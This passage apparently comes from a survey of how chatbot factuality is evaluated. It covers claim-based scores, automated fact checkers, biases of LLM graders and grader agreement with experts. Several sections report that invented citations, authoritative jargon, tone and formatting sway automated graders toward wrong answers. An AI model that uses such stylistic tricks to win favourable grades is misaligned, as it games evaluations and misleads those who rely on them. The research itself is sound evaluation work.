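The combined score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. If an answer makes 10 claims, 8 of them are supported, and K is 16, then precision is 8/10 = 0.8 and recall is 8/16 = 0.5. The combined score is (2 × 0.8 × 0.5)/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62.

Suppose another chatbot answers the same question with 20 claims, of which 14 are supported. Its precision is 0.7, its recall is 0.875, and its combined score is 0.78. It scores higher than the first answer even though it makes six unsupported claims and the first makes two. If K were 8, both answers would have full recall and the first would score higher, 0.89 to 0.82. Choosing K therefore means deciding how many unsupported claims to accept in exchange for extra detail.

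Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that this choice matters in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which compared five training methods meant to make a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, more factual. When they set K to the median number of claims, changing which models' answers went into the median shifted the scores of identical answers by more than 0.1. One method's biographies were about a sentence long and had the highest precision but the lowest combined score.

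Recall of this kind measures only the amount of true material, so an answer can score well without containing what the reader needs. True but irrelevant claims raise both precision and recall. Amatya and colleagues found such claims in 36 to 46% of the longer biographies, depending on the model. Removing them from the long answers in their tests lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points. The true effect is probably smaller, because a human check suggested that nearly half of the removed claims were relevant.

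### The accuracy of automated checkers

According to *TriQua* (2026), FActScore pioneered splitting an answer into parts and checking each one. It was introduced in 2023 for biographies, and its score is simply precision. SAFE (2024) searches the web for evidence and introduced the target number K. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims. VeriFastScore (2025) uses one trained model to extract and check all the claims together.

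In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared these systems with FIRE and their own system, EAVer. FIRE keeps searching until it can decide on a claim. EAVer groups related claims, searches only when it is unsure, and reuses the evidence within a group. The results below are for FaStFact-Bench, a set of answers with human labels, except the number of searches, which is averaged over two test sets. Macro-F1 averages how well a system identifies supported claims and how well it identifies unsupported ones, so a system that accepts every claim scores poorly.

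| System | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 36 | 47% | 64.6 |
| SAFE | 107 | 66% | 62.1 |
| VeriScore | 19 | 50% | 60.9 |
| FIRE | 38 | 48% | 69.3 |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 36% | 65.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 42% | 72.2 |
| EAVer | 3 | 36% | 74.1 |

Even the best systems accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. A strong general model working from memory did better than all the older systems that searched. However, the comparison counts a verdict only if the system's wording of the claim resembles one on the human list. FActScore and FIRE matched that list poorly, so their results cover only some of the claims.

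Amatya and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern for VeriScore. Two of them labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. On the claims where their labels agreed, VeriScore was correct for 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its main fault was rejecting supported claims. The claims they agreed on were probably easier than average, and the two studies used different answers. A team that relies on such a checker should measure both kinds of error on its own material.

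The text around a claim can mislead a checker too. Niwa and colleagues gave six models claims, each with the passage that settled it, and then added the original question and full answer. One small open model, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54% of claims as supported without this added context and 93% with it, even though it was told to judge only the claim. The two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, changed much less. Checking claims out of context protects weaker checkers from a persuasive answer, but it also hides how the claims fit together.

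### True claims and wrong answers

Answer A to the pH question would do fairly well under claim-by-claim checking. Its four claims are that hydrochloric acid is strong, it releases all its hydrogen ions, the negative logarithm of 10⁻⁸ is 8, and the pH is 8. Only the last is false, so the answer's precision is 75%. If the answer had omitted the pH and left readers to infer it, every claim would be true, but the answer would still mislead them.

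Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this weakness in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, using summaries of books and television episodes. They had a model retell the events of accurate summaries in a different order, which changed what seemed to cause what. In one example, the new order suggests that a woman's outing with another man provoked her partner's violence, although the violence came first. FActScore scored the accurate summary higher than the misleading one about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The best result, 64%, came from GPT-4o mini reading the whole text. Technical answers rarely tell stories, but they often explain causes, so they could mislead in the same way by presenting true findings in the wrong order.

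Giving every claim equal weight is a more common problem. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to remove or falsify the most important fact in each of several thousand answers. One falsified answer made Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. The table gives average results for questions with a single correct answer. GPT-4o also labeled which claims were vital and compiled the lists of required facts from source documents.

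| Measure | Original answer | Key fact missing | Key fact false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims that are supported (FActScore) | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital claims that are supported | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Vital required facts that are present | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore by only 6 points, because the answers averaged 22 claims and most of the others were still true. Counting only the vital claims made the drop four times as large. Neither measure detected missing facts, because both check only the claims an answer contains.

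An average over all claims can also hide poor accuracy on the claims that matter most. In the test by Niwa and colleagues, only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and all six models checked these less accurately than the supplementary ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was 67% accurate on direct claims and 77% on supplementary ones. The difference was statistically significant for three of the six models.

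### Poor evidence and faulty splitting

A true claim can fail the check because the search didn't find the right page. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against web search results and against each person's Wikipedia article. Precision was about 20 points lower with Wikipedia, and the ranking of the training methods changed. Much technical knowledge is in textbooks, standards and subscription journals, so a chatbot that gives correct specialist detail may look less accurate than one that repeats common facts.

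Splitting can change what a claim means. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a FActScore-style splitter dropped the figure from "1,000 years" and turned a report of what people said they thought into a statement of the belief as fact. This kind of splitting lowered the checker's score from 0.69 to 0.49 on one set of claims about COVID-19, but raised it from 0.54 to 0.75 on a set of scientific claims.

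Current language models can split text into claims very reliably. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims from 15 answers and found one that misstated the original and three omissions. But the split can vary from run to run. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims less than half the time. If one chatbot narrowly beats another, the result should therefore hold up in a second run before anyone relies on it.

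### Experts who mark the faulty passages

A domain expert can mark the faulty passages in a whole answer without splitting it into claims. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) collected such marks for 698 questions in seven fields, including physics, economics and law. Each question had a popular answer from Reddit and one from GPT-4. The experts marked false statements, irrelevant material, incomplete passages and unhelpful references or examples, as well as false assumptions in the question. They explained each of their roughly 1,800 marks. For example, one expert marked the statement that uranium is a fairly rare element and cited the World Nuclear Association to dispute it.

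For factual accuracy, relevance and completeness, the score is:

score = 1 − (sentences with an error / all sentences)

Both kinds of answer scored well on factual accuracy and relevance but poorly on completeness and references. Experts preferred GPT-4's answers 81% of the time, but the marks showed that some of its web links were wrong or invented, which the preference alone would have hidden.

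Like FActScore, the formula doesn't weight errors by how serious they are, so one false sentence in twenty lowers the score by 5% whether it is trivial or dangerous. Agreement between the experts on their overall preferences was also low. On a subset of the questions, alpha averaged 0.36, and in physics it was 0.01. These figures don't cover the marked passages, which may be easier to agree on because each comes with a reason that another expert can check.

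### Combining the methods

Rubrics and claim checks miss different errors. Wanner and colleagues found that removing the key fact didn't affect the claim-based measures, but it nearly halved the share of vital required facts that were present. A list of required facts is essentially a short rubric. Such a list would not have caught the claim that Paris is in Asia, which a claim check should catch easily. Some newer systems combine the two. According to *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), VeriFact checks an answer's claims and also builds a set of reference facts to judge what is missing.

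For a technical question, the rubric should give the correct conclusion and the points needed to support it. An automated checker can then check the answer's claims, including those the rubric doesn't cover. An expert can review the claims the checker refutes or can't resolve, and read the whole answer for misleading implications. If the expert confirms a false claim that would change the conclusion, that error can trigger a gate instead of being averaged into the score. The other checks are still needed because experts miss errors too.

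Checking every claim by hand is expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $85 for an average answer. Checking only the claims that directly answer the question would cut this to about $21, but incidental claims, such as which continent Paris is on, would go unchecked. A compromise that costs less than checking everything is to have people check all the direct claims and a random sample of the rest, which also gives an estimate of how many errors the automated checker misses.

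## What sways automated graders besides correctness

Automated grading is cheap. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) puts the cost of 1,000 comparisons by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $7.28, slightly less than Niwa and colleagues paid people to check a single claim. But an automated grader reads the same text as a human rater, and its verdict can also depend on tone, layout and length.

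### What a grading call contains

A grading call is a single request to a language model. It contains instructions, the user's question and one or two answers, sometimes with a rubric or a reference answer. The model writes a reply, and a short program extracts the verdict from it.

Lukassen and colleagues used the prompt from CALM, an earlier collection of bias tests. Its instructions are to act as an impartial judge, consider the answers' helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignore their order, length and the assistants' names. The question follows, with the two answers labelled A and B. The model writes a short explanation and ends with a letter in double square brackets, and the program takes the last such letter as the verdict. Up to 2% of a grader's replies contained no verdict, for example because the model refused, and the researchers excluded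 these.

A rubric-grading call can be simpler. In one prompt used in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), the model receives a conversation and one criterion, and returns only "true" or "false".

Accuracy is only one of six qualities in the CALM instructions, so a grader that followed them could still prefer the polished but wrong answer about pH because of its detail. The prompt also allows no tie, so something other than quality has to decide between two equally good answers. Labels that reveal which model wrote an answer can sway the grader, as can the order of the answers. The main problem is that a grader can't read an answer's claims without also reading their wording.

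### Hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced the EMBER benchmark, the first systematic test of how hedging affects automated graders. The researchers had GPT-4o add common expressions of certainty or doubt to existing answers, and people checked that the results read naturally. One hedged answer begins "I'm not sure, but" and then correctly gives 53 as the first prime number after 50. Five models graded 2,000 answers to factual questions one at a time, with a reference answer for each. The table shows how often they accepted answers written by GPT-4.

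| Grader | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |

Four of the five graders accepted fewer answers when they were hedged, whether the answers were right or wrong. Most of the answers were right, so rejecting more of them lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 91% to 76%. Confident phrases didn't increase acceptance either. GPT-4o accepted 91.2% of the right answers that contained them, slightly fewer than when the same answers were plain. These graders differed from the crowdworkers and students in earlier experiments, who tended to reward an assertive tone.

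The grader had a reference answer and only had to compare two facts, so the hedge was irrelevant. People had little trouble with this. Nine annotators, three for each version, judged a sample of 100 answers and were 87.3% accurate on the plain version and 87.0% on the hedged one. Some of the hedges were rather extreme, though. "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" sounds like the start of a refusal, and a grader may have graded it as one.

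EMBER also has 823 pairs of one right and one wrong response to an instruction. GPT-4o chose the right response 93.3% of the time when both were plain and 88.3% when only the right one was hedged. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing. In another test, Llama 3 70B compared responses by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o's responses won 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to them. Both responses could be right in this test, or both wrong, so hedging could affect the result more.

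A grader without a reference answer has some reason to distrust hedged answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. But 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so a grader that relied on hedging would miss most errors. The level of hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

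### Wrong answers that sound scholarly

EMBER's graders are now several generations old. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three newer ones: Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B. They had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrite pairs of right and wrong answers in three ways, with 500 pairs for each:

- **Authority:** the wrong answer gained invented citations, famous institutions and academic jargon, while the right one stayed plain.
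- **Confidence:** the wrong answer became assertive and the right one hesitant.
- **Formatting:** the wrong solution to a maths problem gained typeset equations and step headings, like a textbook, while the right one was plain text.

Yin and colleagues also tried two corrections. In the first, they added a warning to the prompt that named the bias. In the second, which they call self-debiasing, the grader gives a verdict, checks it for the named bias, and then decides again. The table gives the share of pairs that each grader got wrong.

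| Rewriting | Grader | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.2% | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 28.8% | 17.2% | 17.6% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 49.0% | 25.2% | 34.4% |
| Confidence | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 7.6% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 7.2% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
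| | gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 8.8% | 9.2% | 4.4% |

Invented authority misled the graders far more often than an assertive tone or textbook layout did. This comparison uses error rates on the rewritten pairs, and the graders may have made some of the same mistakes on the originals. But not knowing the answers probably explains little of Opus's result. Opus seems to have known most of them, since it got 99% of the confidence pairs right and the authority pairs came from the same collection of questions.

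The warning corrected 62 of Opus's 106 authority errors, and self-debiasing corrected 28. In a typical failure, the grader's critique correctly labelled the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still reported no bias because the answer was relevant to the question. On formatting, self-debiasing cut errors by a third to a half, while the warning made all three graders very slightly worse.

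Both corrections may look better here than they would in practice, because the suspicious style was always on the wrong answer. A grader could get every authority pair right by choosing the answer without citations, without checking any facts. The warning may have worked partly by pushing graders toward that answer, which would do harm if the answer with citations were the right one. People who use a grader also rarely know in advance which bias to name. When the critique mentioned only "any systematic bias", Opus's authority errors fell from 21.2% to 19.2%. When it included definitions of all seven biases in the study, they fell to 15.6%, as low as when it named the relevant bias.

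### Tests on current models

Lukassen and colleagues avoided one-sided cues by adding padding and citations to the better answer too. Their graders included five models from 2026: Claude Sonnet 5.5, the smaller Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They measured the share of verdicts that changed after an alteration, subtracted the share that changed when they resent the same prompt, and called the difference a bias only if it was clearly above 5 percentage points.

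By this standard, none of the five graders was biased by the order of the answers, by a claim that most people preferred one of them, or by famous model names. All five were biased against padding, so a better answer lost votes when it grew longer without saying more, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. Emotional tone and invented citations still changed verdicts, at least as much as they did in the models of 2024. On maths and science questions, the graders chose the better answer 94 to 98% of the time before the answers were altered and 77 to 84% afterwards, averaged over the tests.

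On those questions, both answers reached the correct result and the "better" one was just clearer and more coherent, so the drop does not mean that the graders accepted more false statements. An angry rewrite that includes "for crying out loud" may really be worse to read. Some of the invented citations were absurd, such as a remark by Nelson Mandela about a bird leaving its nest, and a grader is arguably right to mark them down. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge both points. Their results are good evidence that tone affects an overall preference, but weak evidence on whether it hides a factual error.

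The study also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of grader that returns a probability for each option and writes no explanation. These cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models and were more biased. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Low confidence usually gave some warning that a verdict might change, but tone and citations on the better answer reversed even confident verdicts.

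Other tests disagree about how robust graders are. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how answer length affected 21 graders on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and found a bias below 0.011 for each. The paper cautions that it used only one rubric and one measure of length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases, including assertiveness and authority, and found that most graders were strongly affected by many of them. However, the models it names, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are older.

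In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave automated graders pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, the code behind a chatbot's headings and bullet points. The graders could choose a tie, which was the correct verdict. Each grader's score was the share of its verdicts for Markdown minus the share for plain prose. The scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73 to 97% for every grader except GPT-4o.

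Across these results, style has a large effect when two answers have the same content and a much smaller effect when one is plainly wrong. Textbook formatting led Opus to choose a wrong maths solution in at most 2.4% of Yin's pairs. So a grader may be fairly reliable at catching clear mistakes but still produce a misleading ranking of two chatbots that are about equally accurate.

Automated graders may penalise errors more than the public does. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used 29 properties of answers to predict which of two answers people and models had preferred. With everything else equal, an answer with fewer severe errors had a 76% chance of being preferred by GPT-4 Turbo and a 63% chance of being preferred by human voters. Minor errors made almost no difference to either. But GPT-4 Turbo had also labelled the errors, so the study counted errors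 it could recognise and penalise, while the voters may have noticed others.

### Self-preference

A grader that favours its own answers may be right to do so, because a good model often writes the better one. To separate bias from merit, Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often a grader wrongly marked them as met:

ratio = share of its own failures that the grader passes / average share for unrelated models

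Twelve models wrote answers and graded them, using two benchmarks with criteria that a program can check. One benchmark consists of instructions such as "no commas", and the other of tests that a piece of code must pass. Self-preference is measured by dividing the share of failures a grader passes in its own answers by the share it passes in answers from other model families. A grader that passes 15% of the failures in its own answers and 10% of those in other families' answers has a ratio of 1.5, and a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

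Yes-or-no criteria did not remove self-preference, even when the criteria were objective. On the instructions, 11 of the 12 self-preference ratios were above 1, though only two were statistically significant. On the coding tests, eight were significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. That figure makes GPT-5's bias look worse than it is. GPT-5 judged 97% of the coding criteria correctly, so it probably passed very few of the other models' failures, and a few mistakes about its own code could then produce a huge ratio.

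A model that misunderstands a problem when answering it may also misunderstand it when grading, without any favouritism. Pombal and colleagues partly controlled for this by comparing code that was about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest of the four difficulty groups and between 7 and 15 in the other three. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b was 6 overall but 1.1 in the hardest group.

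Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a stricter control for self-preference. They took comparisons in which the grader's own answer was the worse one and replaced it with another model's bad answer to the same question. If the grader votes for that answer just as often, it is poor at judging the question rather than biased towards its own answers. For example, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers to reading questions an average 35.3% chance of being better, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty about which answer was better explained about 90% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance. Most of the models were small or old, so GPT-5 could behave differently.

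HealthBench's criteria need judgement, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models from different families as the reference to measure self-preference. Criteria that deduct points were more open to self-preference than those that award them. This is a concern for accuracy, because rubrics often use deductions to penalise invented or dangerous statements. Criteria about communication, global health and emergency referrals were also more open to it, while those about following instructions were among the least affected. Compared with how it scored other models, GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. The Llama 4 models showed no clear self-preference.

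### How well the usual remedies work

Telling a grader to ignore style is the easiest remedy, but it works unevenly. The CALM prompt already includes an instruction not to consider length, yet all five 2026 models still penalised padding. Yin's warning removed 40 to 56% of authority errors but no formatting errors.

In Soumik's tests, asking graders for step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced their preference for Markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Soumik also added a rubric and ran every comparison in both orders, Claude's agreement with human votes rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its preference for Markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Better agreement with human votes therefore does not prove that a grader has stopped responding to style.

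Rewriting both answers in a neutral style removes the stylistic cue. Stripping out Markdown is easy and shouldn't change any claims, except in tables and equations that depend on their layout. Rewriting the sentences is riskier because the model may also correct or introduce errors. It also can't help when the grader misjudges the content itself. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) rewrote 72 human solutions to maths problems in a standard format, all of which a grader had misjudged by at least two points. The grader was still at least two points out on 88.9% of them and gave exactly the right score to only two.

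A small change in wording can reduce a grader's preference for its own answers more effectively than a thorough rewrite. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) replaced two words with synonyms in a grader's own answer. When that answer was wrong, four additional graders chose the rival's correct answer 3 to 7 percentage points more often. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and edited answers. Mahbub and Feng then had each grader paraphrase the rival's answer so that both would be in the grader's style, and self-preference increased. They conclude that once the styles match, the grader chooses the answer it agrees with. A neutral style cannot remove this preference, because agreeing with an answer is also how a grader recognises a correct one.

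A panel of graders from different companies helps against self-preference because each grader favours a different chatbot. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five models from five families, which was at least as accurate as the individual graders and showed less self-preference, but did not eliminate it. A panel protects less against style bias, because graders from different companies often have the same preferences and a majority vote can't correct an error that most of them make. Four of the five graders Soumik tested clearly favoured Markdown. In Lukassen's tests, some emotional rewrites changed almost every grader's verdict, while others changed almost none.

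Developers can measure the remaining effect on their own grader by testing it with the plain and polished versions of true and false answers suggested earlier for human raters. If the grader picks 6.98 on the pH question in either style, its verdict probably depends on the chemistry. A verdict that changes when the styles are swapped depends on the style.

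## How closely automated graders match experts

An automated grader that ignores style can still misjudge whether an answer is factually correct. To measure how often this happens, researchers have the grader and domain experts judge the same answers, then count how often their verdicts match. This agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts agree with each other.

### Agreement on which answer is better

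Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested chatbots on work from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets and slide decks. Experts from each occupation compared a chatbot's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and spent over an hour on an average comparison. OpenAI, which ran the test, also built an automated grader from GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. A win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and agreement between two verdicts is:

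agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, where a coin flip would get 50%. The experts agreed with each other only 70.8% of the time, so replacing the grader with another expert would have raised agreement by just five points.

The experts' figure is a benchmark and not a strict upper limit. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, that each expert picks it with probability p, and that experts make their mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

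expert–expert agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Ignoring ties, if two experts agree 70.8% of the time, each picks the better answer about 82% of the time. A perfect grader would then agree with a single expert about 82% of the time, more often than another expert does. By the same reasoning, a grader that agrees with experts 65.7% of the time picks the better answer about 74% of the time. These figures are rough because experts can share a mistake or want different things from an answer.

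The gap is much wider for scientific questions. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models judge 2,000 pairs of cited answers that researchers had already voted on. The best grader, OpenAI's o3, matched the researchers' votes 65.1% of the time, almost the same as in GDPval. But when a second researcher from a similar field judged a sample of 400 pairs, the two researchers agreed 82% of the time. Under the assumptions above, the researchers would pick the better answer 90% of the time and o3 69% of the time. The real gap may be wider, because the researchers could apparently also vote for a tie, while the graders' test left ties out.

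When researchers judged a pair again after at least two weeks, they gave the same verdict 94% of the time. So careless voting can't explain most of the automated graders' shortfall.

These graders are now more than a year old, and current models may do better. In SciArena, though, the newer GPT-5 matched 63.2% of the votes at its high reasoning setting, about two points below o3, which could be chance.

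An earlier study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), found the same pattern in health advice. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, while the dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised agreement by four points in each field, but that is equivalent to one question out of 25.

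People without training agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time in both fields. This may be partly because GPT-4, like many lay readers, favored detailed answers. Its explanations often equated length with clarity, and it missed harmful advice that the experts objected to. One psychologist, for instance, rejected an answer that gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms.

Matching experts' preferences also differs from judging accuracy. In GDPval, the experts rated Claude Opus 4.1 highest overall, and it did especially well on layout and formatting. GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. A grader that scored only the correctness of calculations would have matched the experts less often.

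### Agreement on checkable criteria

Automated graders agree with experts far more often when they judge one specific requirement. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of professional work with drawings, maps and other visual material, used rubrics with an average of 71 criteria per task. Each criterion states the expected value or property, so the grader, GPT-6 Luna, checks the finished work without solving the task or seeing the input files. On 50 tasks, it agreed with experts on 96.2% of criteria, while the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. Chance alone would produce 57.6% agreement, so the grader's kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.91.

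Criteria alone are not enough to produce such figures. In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had three language models and three financial analysts apply yes-or-no criteria to reports on shares and markets. Some criteria concerned instructions, while others concerned insight or readability, which leave more room for opinion. The models agreed with the analysts 84.8% of the time, slightly more than the analysts agreed with each other. The study also reports 98.67% agreement, but that figure is inflated because it covers only the 71% of cases in which all three models agreed with each other and all three analysts did too.

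| Study | What the rater decides | Grader with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues, mental health | Which answer is better | 60% | 72% |
| Szymanski and colleagues, dietetics | Which answer is better | 64% | 75% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Which answer is better | 65.1% | 82% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of work is better | 65.7% | 70.8% |
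| Luan and colleagues | Whether a report meets a criterion | 84.8% | 81.1% |
| Singh and colleagues | Whether the work has a stated value or property | 96.2% | 99.8% |

The graders in the last two rows are newer, which may explain part of the difference. But experts also agree with each other more often on stated values (almost 100%) than on preferences (71% to 82%), and human experts did not improve that much in two years, so most of the difference seems to come from what raters are asked to judge. To give an overall preference, a rater has to find the errors, decide how serious they are, and weigh them against everything else, whereas a criterion with a stated value only requires comparing the answer with that value.

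This also limits what we can conclude from the higher figures. Singh's result shows that the grader can apply a good rubric, but it doesn't measure how the grader handles false statements that no criterion covers. The researchers also left the less important criteria out of the agreement study and removed some of the easy passes.

Even an error rate of 3.8% matters when chatbots' scores are close. At that rate, a grader makes nearly three mistakes on a rubric of 71 criteria. The two leading models in MKA, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 73.3% and 71.9%. If the grader's mistakes favoured one of them, they could easily account for the difference. Singh and colleagues treat the two models as statistically tied on their main measure.

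### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Two equally accurate graders can make opposite mistakes, such as one passing wrong answers and the other failing right ones. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 grader designs, combining ten models with three instruction lengths and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design was given the verified answers and judged 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

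The designs averaged 96.5% accuracy, and the least accurate reached 92.7%. These figures are probably somewhat too high. When at least 90% of the designs agreed, the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth, which settled 553 of the 600 cases. A mistake shared by nearly all the designs therefore counted as correct.

The study measures leniency as the share of a grader's mistakes in which it passes a wrong answer. This share fell from 81.3% with the shortest instructions to 52.4% with the longest, which added detailed principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. Accuracy hardly changed. At 96.5% accuracy, a grader makes 21 mistakes in 600 verdicts. It would pass about 17 wrong answers and fail about 4 right ones with the short instructions, compared with about 11 and 10 with the long ones.

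Longer instructions did not make graders better overall, but they changed the results. In this example, the short instructions would raise the chatbot's score by about two percentage points and the long ones by almost nothing. A team that changed the grader's instructions between two rounds of testing could mistake the difference for a change in the chatbot.

The choice of grading model mattered even more. On the 124 answers where most but not all designs agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by passing wrong answers, while GPT-5.5 erred only by failing right ones. Gemini's leniency may partly reflect a bias toward answers from another Google model. Reasoning effort had no clear effect on accuracy or leniency.

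### Good ranking and harsh marks

Scores on a scale can go wrong in a similar way. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models marked 56 student projects that university teaching assistants had already marked. The comparison used 22 rubric items worth 100 points in total.

| Grader | Correlation with the teaching assistants' marks | Average difference from them, in points |
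|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.74 | −41.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.71 | −21.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.70 | −40.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.69 | −10.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.68 | −26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.61 | −48.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | −6.3 |

Correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, and it ignores a constant difference. If a grader took 41 points off every project, its correlation would still be a perfect 1. Opus had the highest correlation but would typically give about 34 to a project that a teaching assistant marked 75. Haiku's average mark was the closest to the teaching assistants', but its ranking of the projects was the worst. With only 56 projects, the small differences between the top five correlations could be due to chance, but the differences in harshness are far too large to be.

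The comparison can't show which side is right, since teaching assistants may mark generously. If one grader is equally harsh to two chatbots, the harshness doesn't affect how they compare, but it does matter when there is a pass mark or when different graders score different chatbots.

Alexander also planted errors in one finished, model-written project and had the same seven graders mark each altered version three times. The unchanged project averaged 95%. A false headline result lowered this only to 92%, and naming the wrong data source lowered it to 93%. A single grader's marks for the same project varied by almost 4 points on average, so drops of this size are hard to tell from noise. The graders may still have detected the errors and deducted only the few points that the rubric allows.

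One planted error did have a large effect. When the project used invented data and described them as real, the average score fell to 14%. The rubric gives an automatic zero for this, which six of the seven graders applied every time, while the seventh, Haiku, gave the project 100%.

### What a reference answer adds

A reference answer makes grading easier because the grader can compare two answers without first solving the problem. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) tested this with three models that are now very old: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-3.5. Each model answered 100 questions from each of three question sets. The three models and three graduate students then graded the answers as true or false, using the correct answers as references.

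A model could grade answers to questions that it often got wrong itself. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the students judged only 60% of Mistral's own answers correct. When Mistral graded Llama's answers using reference answers, its agreement with the students' majority verdict reached a kappa of 0.78. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results, small models also accurately graded answers to Humanity's Last Exam, although they could probably answer few of its questions themselves.

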